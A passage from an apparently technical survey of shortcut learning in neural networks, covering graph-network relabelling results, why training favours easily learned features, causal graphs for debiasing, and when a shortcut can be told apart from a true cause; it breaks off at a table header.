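The heterophily figures suggest this. When k equally common labels are assigned to nodes at random, a share 1 − 1/k of the links joins nodes with different labels: 0.5 for two labels, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The highest levels in the study matched these values for both two-label datasets and the four-label one, and reached 0.85 for the eight-label one. On the two-label datasets, the networks scored between 0.53 and 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On BA-Shapes and BA-Community, they scored well above what guessing among equally common labels would give, so either some pattern must have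 survived or some labels must have become much more common than others.

For two balanced classes, a level of 0.5, where half the links cross between classes, is also the worst case in Ma and colleagues' statistical model. If two nodes are linked with probability p when they share a class and q when they don't, averaging over neighbours multiplies the distance between the class means by (p − q)/(p + q). This factor is zero at a level of 0.5 and grows in magnitude above it, with the sign reversed. Labels can alternate along a tree, a six-node cycle or a grid, so levels close to 1 were possible, but the study only went up to 0.5.

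Identical features limit accuracy further. *Universality and Approximation Rates of Graph Neural Networks with Random Features* (2026) explains that ordinary message passing gives two nodes the same vector if they start with the same features and have equivalent neighbourhoods at every distance. Suppose a six-node cycle is attached to the tree at one of the cycle's nodes. That node's two neighbours in the cycle are mirror images, so the network must give them the same label. If relabelling gave them different labels, one of the two predictions must be wrong.

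This also suggests another reading of the PGExplainer result. A GCN takes its neighbours' features as input, but labels are used only in training. If four nodes in each cycle have label 0, two have label 1, and their positions vary at random, then no rule based on structure can average more than two-thirds accuracy, and the best rule is to predict 0 for every node in the cycle. A network that learned this rule would make exactly the error that Wang and colleagues show, without ignoring any better feature. PGExplainer would highlight the cycle in either case, because most nodes in a cycle have no links outside it.

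The loss curves are hard to reconcile with a shortcut, since an easily learned feature that predicts the training labels should make the loss fall quickly. The networks also did badly on the same kind of data they trained on, where a shortcut should work.

It is also unclear which features the networks received. Wang and colleagues state that all nodes in a subgraph share the same feature, a vector of ones. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) points out that if every node starts with the same vector, taking the mean or maximum over neighbours gives every node that vector again. GAT takes a weighted mean, so it would have to give every node in Tree-Cycles the same label, yet it scored 0.994 on the original labels. Either the features differed between the tree and the cycles, or the networks had other information, such as the number of links. If the features differed, they revealed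 the original labels, and relabelling broke that connection as well.

A more convincing test keeps the true labels and varies only their association with the shortcut, as Chen and colleagues did with houses and hexagons. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) uses images of handwritten digits converted into graphs, where each node is a patch of the image and its feature is the patch's average colour. The experiment makes the colour of the rightmost patches correlate with the digit. The shape still determines the label, so a network that relies on the coloured patches does so even though the shape would have been enough to identify the digit.

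### Why training favours the easier feature

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the training label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They generated data with a core feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that agreed no more often, then enlarged the shortcut to make it more available. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically optimal classifier used the shortcut somewhat, so they measured how far each network's reliance on it exceeded the optimum. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger, networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more.

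The same happened with images. ResNet-18, a standard image network, had to classify pictures by the colour of a small square. The square's colour was the core feature, and a circle four times as large was the shortcut. The network relied more on the circle even when it was less predictive. On the waterbird pictures, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy for birds on the "wrong" background. Repetition also counts as enlargement in this framework. A ring that occurs many times in a molecule should therefore be more available than a functional group that occurs once, although Hermann and colleagues did not test graphs.

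Availability matters even when the core feature predicts the label perfectly, as it did in Puli and colleagues' linear experiment. The model was about 90% accurate on new examples where the large shortcut coordinate agreed with the label and about 30% accurate where it disagreed, although it had brought the training loss on such exceptions close to zero by memorising noise.

Memorising the exceptions took only small weights because the data had 298 noise coordinates. Adding one exception's noise vector to the weights raises that example's own score by about 298, but typically moves any other example's score by only about 17, the square root of 298, so the model can correct exceptions with little effect on the rest. A large shortcut plus some memorised noise can therefore need smaller weights than the perfect feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the model relies more on the shortcut than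 on the perfect feature if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise coordinates for each exception, and the shortcut is large enough. Puli (2024), in *Unlocking AI outside the training distribution*, reports the same failure in a two-layer neural network, whose test accuracy was still below 40% after 40,000 passes through the data.

Changing the loss function can remove this preference. When there are more examples than coordinates, the only linear classifier that gives every example the same margin, or distance from the decision boundary, uses the perfect feature alone. Puli and colleagues therefore designed losses that start to rise again once an example's margin passes a threshold. Linear models trained this way reached near-perfect test accuracy without any record of the shortcut. The argument depends on having a feature that determines the label. If some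 training labels are wrong, the causal feature no longer gives every example the same margin.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models had little bias towards available features, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because the classes in Hermann and colleagues' data overlapped. No linear model could fit every example, so there was a single best weighting, and enlarging a feature only made its weight smaller. In Puli and colleagues' data, many weightings fit perfectly, and the optimiser's tendency towards small weights determined which one it found. For networks with one nonlinear layer, Hermann and colleagues derive a bias towards available features even when classes overlap, using an approximation that treats the network as very wide.

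A feature can also be easier to learn because it is simpler. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a label that depends on whether two binary inputs, the causal pair, differ. Neither input alone predicts the label, but a third input, the shortcut, usually agrees with it. They prove that a two-layer network trained on small batches learns the shortcut first. The network's reliance on both the shortcut and the causal pair grows exponentially at first, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the square root of the number of inputs. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples produce very little gradient, so it almost stops learning the causal pair.

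If exceptions to the shortcut become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy on those exceptions tends to zero, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the pair without the shortcut. In simulations with more exceptions, the network eventually learned the pair using separate neurons, but it also kept the shortcut.

Some debiasing methods, including the one Wang and colleagues propose, assume that whatever a network learns fastest is the shortcut. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that networks learn the shortcut faster early in training, but only if it is strong enough relative to the core feature. Li and colleagues prove, more generally, that networks tend to first learn the features that explain more variance. A causal feature can explain more variance than the shortcut, and a method that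 relies on learning speed would then mistake the causal feature for the shortcut.

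## From a graph of biased training to a debiased graph

A graph of the training data shows how a shortcut S came to be associated with the label. To decide how a model should handle the shortcut, a designer also has to draw how the model gets from its input to its prediction Ŷ, then remove arrows until S can reach Ŷ only in acceptable ways. The resulting debiased graph is a specification that a trained model may not meet.

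### Choosing which arrows to cut

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, mark every arrow in the data graph that may change between environments and look for open paths that contain one. The same approach works on a graph that includes the model:

1. Add the model's representation R and its prediction Ŷ to the data graph, with an arrow into R from every part of the input that the model can use.
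2. List every open path from S to Ŷ.
3. Mark the unwanted paths.
4. Choose an arrow to cut on each unwanted path.
5. For each cut, write down what must be true of the trained model if the arrow is really gone.

In the molecule graph, an unrecorded chemical family U affects both the functional group C and the rings S. Step 1 adds C → R, S → R and R → Ŷ, which creates two open paths from S to Ŷ. On S → R → Ŷ, the rings themselves change the prediction, which is unwanted. The other path, S ← U → C → R → Ŷ, exists because molecules with rings tend to have the functional group, which the model should detect. Debiasing should therefore cut S → R. (Cutting R → Ŷ would also close the unwanted path, but the model could then no longer use C.) If the cut succeeds, changing the rings but not the functional group leaves the prediction the same.

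Step 3 takes judgement, because a path can be unwanted even if every arrow on it is causal. Subbaswamy and colleagues discuss a model trained to predict death from pneumonia, which learned that asthma lowers the risk. The hospital had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where fewer of them died. Asthma did lead to better care, but only through this admission policy, and the model was meant to help decide whom to admit. If the hospital had recorded intensive care, the model could have conditioned on it and closed the path.

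The tools for step 4 differ in precision. Conditioning can open or close a path, while intervening on a variable deletes every arrow into it. A counterfactual calculation can delete a single arrow by giving a variable a reference value for one of its effects and its actual value for the rest. In an X-ray example from Subbaswamy and colleagues, an unrecorded hospital department links pneumonia to the style of the image, such as its orientation and colouring. Conditioning on either the style or the X-ray opens this path, so with conditioning alone, the only stable prediction is the overall frequency of pneumonia. Intervening on style removes the department's influence on it and lets the model use the X-ray. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018) calls this "graph surgery" because the model learns from a hypothetical process that assigns the style directly. A stable model does better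 than an unstable one in the worst environment but can do worse on average.

A designer can cut only the arrows that belong to the model, such as S → R, not U → C or U → S. Rebalancing the data can remove the association between rings and label, but the model can still use the rings.

### Not responding to S, and being independent of S

The cut in the molecule graph requires that Ŷ does not respond to S. Veitch and colleagues call this property counterfactual invariance and define it as f(X(s)) = f(X(s′)) for all values s and s′, where X(s) is what the input would have been if S had been s. This differs from requiring Ŷ to be independent of S, which means that the model gives each answer at the same rate for every value of S. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

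The table compares three classifiers on the invented molecule data, where 82% of molecules with a ring and 18% of those without one have the functional group.

| Classifier | Flagged, among molecules with / without a ring | Flagged, if every molecule were given / stripped of a ring | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the group | 82% / 18% | 50% / 50% | 100% |
| Uses only the ring | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 82% |
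| Independent of the ring | 50% / 50% | 30% / 70% | 68% |

The debiased graph describes the first classifier. The ring never affects its predictions, but they remain associated with the ring because the group is associated with it. In general, the predictions of a model that uses only C stay correlated with S whenever C is correlated with S.

The third classifier flags half the molecules in each category. To do this, it flags only 61% of the molecules that have both ring and group, and 39% of those that have neither. Adding a ring can now change a molecule from flagged to unflagged, so the classifier responds to the shortcut in the opposite direction. No classifier whose answers are independent of the ring can exceed 68% accuracy on these data.

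Independence puts no limit on how strongly a model responds to S in individual cases. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, give an example in which a fair coin decides whether the output equals S or its opposite. The output is independent of S, but changing S always changes it. They prove that no set of independences limits how often changing S changes the output. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows that even if a predictor gives positive decisions equally often in every group, one can construct a causal model that fits the data and in which individual decisions depend on group membership.

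Conversely, a model that does not respond to S must satisfy certain independences, which depend on the graph. Fawkes and Evans show that Ŷ must be independent of S given any valid adjustment set. For the molecules, either U or C is such a set. For example, among molecules that have the functional group, the first classifier flags those with and without rings equally often. But nobody recorded U, and measuring C may be the problem the model is supposed to solve. In other graphs, such as C → Y ← U → S, Ŷ must be independent of S without any conditioning, because C and S are already independent.

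Non-response can also be a very strict requirement. Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a function that never responds to S must use nothing that S affects. Exceptions require a coincidence, such as S adding 2 to a number when the function uses only whether that number is odd. If S affects every part of the input, as a hospital's equipment might affect every pixel of a scan, a learned model that never responds to S almost always has to give the same answer to everyone.

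Tools that explain predictions can also mix up the two requirements. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that outputs its first input and ignores its second, on data where the two inputs are always equal. Shapley values credit each input with a share of the difference between a prediction and the average prediction. The second input gets half the credit if the calculation fills in missing inputs from their distribution given the known ones, and none if it ignores the known inputs when filling in the missing ones. Zero is correct, because the model never uses the second input. Janzing and colleagues also distinguish an object's real features from the numbers that go into the algorithm. Editing the numbers for a ring tests S → R directly, but a chemist who adds a real ring may change other measurements too.

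### One cut in the graph for classifying molecules

Sui and colleagues draw five variables for a network that classifies whole graphs. The input graph G yields both C and S, both feed the representation R, and R determines the prediction:

C ← G → S, C → R ← S, R → Ŷ.

The paths from S to Ŷ are S → R → Ŷ and S ← G → C → R → Ŷ, the same two as in the molecule example with G in place of U. Sui and colleagues consider the effect of C on the prediction and find a backdoor path, C ← G → S → R → Ŷ. They propose to remove it by estimating P(Ŷ | do(C)).

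Intervening on C removes the edge G → C but not S → R. For the classifier that uses only rings, do(C) correctly shows that the functional group has no effect, but every prediction still depends on the rings alone. Removing S → R requires stopping the model from using S, which is a separate task from measuring the effect of C without bias.

Their training procedure tries to make that cut by combining each molecule's estimated causal part with the shortcut parts of other molecules and training the network to give the same answer each time. It swaps vectors inside the network because swapping pieces of real molecules could break the rules of chemical bonding. The cut succeeds only if the prediction stays the same under these swaps and the estimated causal part contains no information about the ring. If ring information has leaked into that part, it stays paired with its own molecule's label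 in every swap, so the training does not push the network to remove it.

The arrows out of G describe how the network processes a molecule, not how the molecule arose, since its functional group and rings are parts of G and neither can change while G stays fixed. If C and S instead make up the graph, as Chen and colleagues assume, the arrows are C → G ← S. Conditioning on G closes the path between C and S when the arrows point out of G, but opens one when they point into it. Rings and functional groups occur together across molecules because of the chemical family, which has no node in Sui and colleagues' drawing.

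### Two cuts in the graph for classifying nodes

Wang and colleagues draw a network that classifies single nodes. Let N be a node's neighbourhood and V the node's own vector. A shortcut subgraph S and a causal subgraph C both lie in the neighbourhood, whose messages update V, and V determines the prediction:

S → N ← C, S ↔ C, N → V → Ŷ, with a loop from V to itself.

They use the double arrow because they think the two subgraphs are hard to separate under heterophily. In homophilic graphs, by contrast, nodes form clear clusters, such as mathematics papers and science papers in a citation network.

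They identify two problems, the confounding path C ← S → N → V → Ŷ and the spillover path S ↔ C. The debiased graph cuts N → V and adds an arrow C → Ŷ, so that the prediction depends on the causal subgraph alone. The new arrow would open the path S ↔ C → Ŷ, so they also require S and C to be independent. The only remaining path is S → N ← C → Ŷ, which is closed at N.

They need the second cut because their stated aim is a prediction uncorrelated with S. If they instead wanted a prediction that does not respond to S, and a hidden common cause linked S and C, removing the shortcut's messages would be enough. The second cut is also harder to make because the link between S and C is in the data, and a network can only make the vectors it learns for S and C independent of each other.

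The shortcut can remain even when the two vectors are independent. Suppose that in the molecule data one vector records whether the functional group is present, and the other records whether the ring and group agree (both present or both absent). The ring and group agree in 82% of molecules with the group and 82% of those without it, so the vectors are independent. But a classifier that receives both vectors, as the one in Wang and colleagues' method does, can still work out whether there is a ring.

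They therefore assume more about the trained network than independence. They assume that shuffling the shortcut vectors among nodes barely changes the prediction, that shortcut neighbours carry little weight in the causal branch, and that the part labelled "shortcut" contains the harmful pattern. From these assumptions they prove that message passing has a larger gain in the causal branch than in an ordinary network. The proof assumes that the cuts succeed, so it is not evidence that training achieves them.

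Several features of the drawing need repair before anyone can read paths from it reliably.

The Y at the end of Wang and colleagues' graph must mean the prediction Ŷ, since the arrow into it comes from inside the network. The original graph therefore lacks the true label, and without it, swapping S and C leaves the graph unchanged. The same is true of Sui and colleagues' graph. Adding the true label, with C → Y, gives us a reason to keep C and remove S in the debiased graph.

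V has an arrow to itself because each layer updates it, but the path rules that Wang and colleagues use are for graphs without cycles. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) warns that with such loops an arrow may no longer correspond to a direct cause. We can remove the loop by drawing one copy of V for each layer, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, each with its own arrow from the neighbourhood. This also shows that the cut has to hold in every layer, since shortcut information that enters V₁ passes on to V₃.

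A double arrow (↔) in a causal graph usually stands for an unobserved common cause, and Subbaswamy and colleagues define it that way. Wang and colleagues describe it as interference, in which one neighbour's treatment affects another's outcome, and they read it as S → C when they write the confounding path. If there is a hidden common cause, changing the shortcut S does not change the causal subgraph C, so a good model should not respond. If S acts on C, changing S can change C and with it the true label, so a good model should respond. Influence in both directions would create another cycle.

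N is a collider, a common effect of S and C, so selecting nodes by their neighbourhood can make S and C dependent again. Suppose every neighbour belongs to either the shortcut subgraph or the causal one. Among nodes with exactly ten neighbours, one with seven shortcut neighbours must have three causal ones, even if the two numbers are unrelated across all nodes. An analyst who tests for independence only among nodes with the same number of neighbours would therefore conclude that the second cut had failed, even if it had worked.

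The method runs message passing on a masked neighbourhood, but the cut at N → V, taken literally, would stop all messages from the neighbourhood, including those from C. A more accurate drawing would split N into two parts and cut only the arrow from the shortcut part.

### Separating the data from the learning

Many of these difficulties arise because one drawing has to represent both how the data came about and how a network processes them. Qin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization*, argue that an analysis of the first process does not carry over to the second. They use separate nodes for the true label and the prediction, and they add the learned representation R. They then compare two paths that could bias an estimate of how C affects Y, where X is the input from which the network extracts C and S:

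- With a hidden common cause, the path is C ← X → S ← U → Y. It is closed at S, and adjusting for S opens it.
- With a learned representation, the path is C ← X → S → R ← Y. Training uses the labels, so Y has an arrow into R. Conditioning on R opens the path, and adjusting for S closes it.

The same adjustment therefore helps under one graph and does harm under the other.

Qin and colleagues choose the second graph, but their argument for it is weak. They reason that if C and Y were unconfounded, as in the first graph, a model should generalise, whereas a model trained in the ordinary way on coloured digits failed once the colours no longer matched the labels. But the absence of confounding only helps a model that uses C alone, and the ordinary model also uses colour. They also cite their benchmark results as confirmation. Adjusting for S raised average accuracy over six benchmarks from 72.3%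 to 73.4% with one base method and from 74.0% to 74.8% with another. However, their method also trains on artificially mixed images, which could account for part of these small gains.

The arrow Y → R also belongs to training only. Labels affect the network's weights, and therefore how it represents every later input, but the network receives no label when it classifies a new image. It is clearer to draw one graph for the data, with Y, and another for a single prediction, with Ŷ. Training turns an association between S and Y in the data into a strong arrow S → R in the model's graph.

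### Momentum and pretraining as confounders

Some researchers go further and put part of the training procedure into the graph as a common cause. Two papers from 2020 use the same five arrows for this. Let T be the part of the training procedure in question, R the features that the network computes from an image, and D a component derived from R that reflects what the network saw most in earlier training:

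T → R, T → D, R → D, R → Ŷ, D → Ŷ.

The unwanted path is R ← T → D → Ŷ.

*Long-Tailed Classification by Keeping the Good and Removing the Bad* (Tang, Huang and Zhang, 2020) studies datasets in which a few classes have most of the images. Here T is the optimiser's momentum, a running sum of past gradients that smooths each training step. D is the part of an image's features that points towards the average, which the common classes dominate. Suppose that examples of class A produce the gradient (1, 1) and examples of class B produce (−1, 1). With equal numbers of each, the average is (0, 1), which favours neither class, but with 99 examples of A and one of B it is (0.98, 1). Momentum accumulates this tilt towards A. An optimiser without momentum would follow the same average gradient, though, so the example shows the effect of unequal classes more than the effect of momentum.

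Tang and colleagues want to keep some of the path R → D → Ŷ because resemblance to common classes can be informative. A rare object that looks like things found near a television is more likely to be a remote control than a car. During training, they adjust for momentum, in practice by normalising the lengths of feature and weight vectors. At test time, they subtract the score that D would produce on its own. The table gives their accuracies on ImageNet-LT, where classes have between 5 and 1,280 training images.

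| Method | All classes | Over 100 images | Under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 45.0% | 66.1% | 8.9% |
| Standard cosine classifier | 47.6% | 67.3% | 14.0% |
| Adjustment for momentum | 48.6% | 67.9% | 14.7% |
| The same, with D's score subtracted | 51.8% | 62.7% | 31.6% |

Most of the improvement on rare classes comes from the subtraction, which acts on the path R → D → Ŷ, not the path through momentum. The adjustment alone does only slightly better than the cosine classifier, a standard method that also normalises vectors but needs no causal graph.

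*Interventional Few-Shot Learning* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) takes T to be the knowledge in a pretrained network that must learn new classes from one or five images each. If the few training images of dogs mostly show yellow grass, a network that already recognises grass well may label a lion on yellow grass as a dog. After fine-tuning, a larger pretrained network had higher average accuracy than a smaller one but did worse on test images that looked unlike the training images of their class. The paper's adjustment, which averages over groups of features and over the classes from pretraining, raised the accuracy of fine-tuned classifiers by an average of 3.58 percentage points with one image per class and 1.15 with five.

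It is less clear whether the adjustment made the networks ignore the grass. Yue and colleagues also took the image area that most influenced each prediction and measured how much of it lay on the object. For a linear classifier, the adjustment raised this share only from 25.2% to 26.7% with one training image per class, and from 29.0% to 29.9% with five.

Both papers have a further problem with T. Within one trained network, the momentum history and the pretrained knowledge are the same for every image, so neither can make two other variables vary together. Either may have biased the network towards common classes or familiar backgrounds, but that bias is part of how the network computes D and Ŷ. Confounding by T would appear only across networks with different training histories. Tang and colleagues define momentum as varying with the starting weights and the order of the data, but they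 approximate the average over it from a single run. *Disentangle and Remerge* (2022), which applies a similar graph to object detection with a pretrained teacher network, treats the teacher's knowledge of particular classes as unmeasurable because the input domain is constant for a given task, and instead adjusts for general knowledge about telling objects from background.

Retraining with a different T would test the claim more directly. Tang and colleagues did vary the strength of momentum, and accuracy on rare classes changed more than accuracy on common ones. Yue and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret because their two networks differed in size and architecture but not in pretraining data.

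## What must be known to tell a shortcut from a cause

A designer has to know which feature is the shortcut to cut the arrow from it to the model's representation. A single pooled dataset of inputs and labels, however large, is not enough to identify the shortcut, so the designer also needs extra information or an assumption. If a feature always matches the label, most kinds of extra information no longer help.

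### Two processes that generate the same data

In *ZIN*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) construct two processes that produce the same data but swap the roles of cause and shortcut. In the handwritten-digit version, each image has a shape (0 or 1), a colour (red or green, coded as 0 or 1) and a label (0 or 1). The data come from two environments of equal size.

- Shape is the cause: the label agrees with the shape 75% of the time. The colour then agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
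- Colour is the cause: the label agrees with the colour 85% of the time. The shape then agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Averaged over the environments, the colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in the first process, and the shape agrees with it 75% of the time in the second, so the two processes produce identical pooled data.

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of images if shape is the cause | Share if colour is the cause |
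|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 | 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.6375 |
| yes | no | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 | 0.15 × 0.75 = 0.1125 |
| no | yes | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 | 0.85 × 0.25 = 0.2125 |
| no | no | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 | 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.0375 |

A learner given only the pooled data has no basis for returning one model when shape is the cause and another when colour is. Independence tests don't help, because both processes imply the same independences. Suppose the shortcut later agrees with the label only 10% of the time. If shape is the cause, a model that uses shape is then right 75% of the time and a model that uses colour 10%. If colour is the cause, the model that uses shape is right 10% of the time and the model that uses colour 85%.

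If we knew which environment each image came from, we could tell whether shape or colour is the cause. The cause agrees with the label at the same rate in both environments (75% if it is shape, 85% if it is colour), while the other feature's agreement varies.

Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled data of this kind, another process could generate the same distribution with part of the original shortcut as a cause. They also built both versions of the digits and tested several methods on images where the shortcut agreed with the label 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy for ERM; EIIL, which infers environments from a first model's behaviour; and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which received the true environments.

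| Method | Shape is the cause | Colour is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

In this example, colour predicts the label better than shape does, and the learner can at least detect that difference. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives a case without it. Each graph consists of a causal subgraph and a shortcut subgraph, and each environment is described by how often the causal subgraph disagrees with the label and how often the shortcut does. In the environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3), the causal subgraph is easy to identify because it is wrong 20% of the time in both, while the shortcut's error rate changes from 10% to 30%. Pooling the two environments in equal parts gives (0.2, 0.2), and swapping the subgraphs then leaves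 the data distribution unchanged.

Chen and colleagues rule out such ties by assuming that the causal and shortcut subgraphs differ in how strongly they are associated with the label in every environment. They say that this also resolves the example from *ZIN*, but both processes in that example already satisfy the assumption. In one, the cause is wrong 25% of the time and the shortcut 20% or 10%. In the other, the cause is wrong 15% of the time and the shortcut 20% or 30%. Telling the two subgraphs apart also requires knowing which is stronger, and *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) points out that existing graph methods make opposite assumptions about this. Chen and colleagues' own method did well on synthetic data whichever subgraph was stronger, but no two of their test sets were mirror images of each other, so the tests did not cover the case that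 matters here.

### What breaks the tie

Five kinds of information or belief can distinguish the shortcut from the cause. Each depends on something that the pooled data cannot confirm.

| What the analyst has | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Shortcut labels, a record of S for some examples | Someone has already identified the shortcut, and in some examples it disagrees with the label |
| Environments | The relation between C and Y is the same in all of them, and the relation between S and Y differs |
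| An auxiliary variable, such as time or place | It adds nothing about Y once C is known, and the relation between each shortcut and Y changes with it |
| Edits known to preserve the label | They change only the shortcut, and together they cover every shortcut |
| A belief that the network learns the shortcut first | The causal feature is weaker or harder to learn |

Shortcut labels are the most direct solution, but they are expensive. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that many correction methods need these labels for at least a representative subset of the data, but that the labels are rarely available. When the study replaced true shortcut labels with ones from an automatic tool, the corrections were usually weaker.

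Auxiliary variables are often easier to obtain, because many datasets already record when or where someone collected each example. Lin and colleagues use such a variable to divide the data into groups and look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every group. They prove that the two conditions in the table are necessary and sufficient for their method, given some further technical assumptions. The first condition excludes any variable that directly causes the label or results from it, as well as groups computed from the inputs and labels. If group membership depends on the label, it carries information about the label that C lacks, so even the causal feature's relation to the label can appear to change from group to group.

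Lin and colleagues tested their method on detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling correlated with gender. Without gender labels, ERM's accuracy on the worst test set was 48%. Their method did no better with one auxiliary variable (whether the person was young), but it reached 63% with four variables and 67% with seven. IRM, which was given environments based on gender, reached 75%. One of the seven variables was high cheekbones, which a smile may itself produce, so the method's first condition may not have held. They also used satellite data to classify land cover on a continent absent from the training set. There the method reached 66% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate, compared with 58% for ERM. They attribute the gap between location and climate to climate's direct effect on land cover, which violates the first condition.

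### When the network learns the cause first

Most methods that don't use shortcut labels first train a biased model and then infer the shortcut from its behaviour, according to *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026). This works if the first model relies on the shortcut, as the two-layer network that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed did.

A network can learn the causal feature before the shortcut. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies linear networks that learn features faster when larger clusters of examples share them. A causal feature shared by most examples would have the same advantage as a shortcut.

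A model may not learn the shortcut and the causal feature in separate phases. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) proves for a simple network that ERM learns both at once, and that the shortcut dominates throughout training if its correlation with the label is stronger than the causal feature's. *Complexity Matters* (2024) calls the assumption of a clear separation generally incorrect and constructs a counterexample on which debiasing methods that rely on that assumption fail completely.

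EIIL fails on the digits when the belief is wrong. If colour is the cause, it is also the better predictor, so the first model relies mostly on colour. EIIL treats colour as the shortcut and in effect separates the images where colour agrees with the label from those where it disagrees. Colour is then right for all of one group and none of the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. Shape therefore looks like the stable feature, so the final model uses it. Once shape no longer went with the label, accuracy was 17.8%, compared with 80.1% for ordinary training.

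Chen and colleagues report a similar failure on graphs. DisC, a method built on the same belief, scored 60% where the causal subgraph was more reliable than the shortcut, while ERM scored 77%. But DisC also scored below ERM where the shortcut was more reliable, so a wrong belief cannot fully explain the failure.

### How different the environments must be

Having environments is not enough if the shortcut behaves almost identically in all of them. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how much it varies with a number γ. Hold the causal features fixed, find the average of each shortcut feature in each environment, and take the gap between its highest and lowest averages. γ is the largest such gap among the shortcut features. (If the gap depends on the values of the causal features, γ is the root mean square over those values.)

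Their sharpest result is for a linear model with Gaussian noise, in which each shortcut feature equals the label times a coefficient that varies between environments, plus noise. The number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of input dimensions, k is the number of dimensions that the causal features occupy, and |E| is the number of environments. The numerator counts the parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. With less than half the threshold number of examples, no method can reliably find the causal subspace. With more than twice that number, the error shrinks as the data grow.

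Doubling γ cuts the number of examples needed to a quarter. Doubling the number of environments without changing γ only halves the number needed from each, so the total stays the same. Two hospitals with very different equipment can therefore be more useful than ten similar ones. If the coefficients are the same everywhere, γ is zero and no amount of data is enough.

A large γ can be misleading because it reflects only the shortcut feature that varies most. Suppose hospitals use very different scanners but all print the same marker on images of sick patients. The scanner differences make γ large, but the marker still looks like a cause. The threshold therefore assumes that the environments differ in every shortcut direction, which requires at least d − k + 1 environments. With d = 20 dimensions, k = 4 of them causal, at least 17 environments are needed.

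Zhou and colleagues' simulations mostly used 20 dimensions, four of them causal, but only four environments, so the theorem does not cover them, although the results agree with its general direction. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of causal features that the method correctly selected from 20%, about chance level, to 100%. Using ten times as many examples raised it from 70% to 100%. The evidence from photographs is weaker because the "high diversity" condition for the celebrity faces and waterbird pictures had a weaker shortcut, and ERM, which ignores environments, gained more from it than IRM did.

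Even with enough data, finding the causal features may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct a case with a single causal direction. They start from a prediction problem in which the label depends only on one hidden combination of a few of the many inputs, then add a shortcut whose link to the label varies between environments. An exhaustive search can find the hidden combination from polynomially many examples, but it takes exponential time. A polynomial-time method that succeeded with the same data would also solve the original problem, which they assume is computationally hard.

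The barrier depends entirely on this assumption, which is motivated by the planted clique problem of finding a hidden group of mutually linked nodes in a random graph. Researchers conjecture that no fast algorithm can do this when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of nodes. Zhou and colleagues state that their hypothesis does not follow from known results about planted cliques, and they show that a simple version of the underlying problem is easy. Even under the assumption, the difficulty lies in finding the cause, because a direct comparison of environments reveals the added shortcut, whose covariance with the label differs between them.

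Many practical cases should be easier. If each input feature is either causal or a shortcut, an analyst can compute its correlation with the label in every environment and compare the highest and lowest values. Features that predict the label and whose correlations differ little between environments are candidate causes, as long as the shortcuts' correlations vary noticeably.

### Perfect confounding

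Sometimes the shortcut matches the label in every training example. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses restaurant reviews filtered so that every positive review mentions ambiance and no negative review does. A model that only detects mentions of ambiance makes no errors on these data. Labeling the shortcut adds no information because those labels are identical to the sentiment labels, and reweighting can't help because there are no exceptions to give more weight to. Dividing the reviews into environments doesn't help either, because the match is perfect in each one.

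*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) studies this problem in models that predict sound from video. The event in the video, such as a cup hitting the floor, is the causal feature C, and appearance, such as colour, is the shortcut S. The sound depends on the event and on the scene, such as the distance to the source, but not on appearance. If each event has its own appearance throughout the training data, a model that uses appearance makes the same predictions on those data as one that uses the event. Both models then have the same training loss, so training on more data of the same kind cannot favour either model.

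The main simulation has eight events and eight appearances. Appearance matches the event with probability ρ and is random otherwise. The table shows the mean squared error of an ordinary model on test data where appearance is always random.

| Training steps | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1 |
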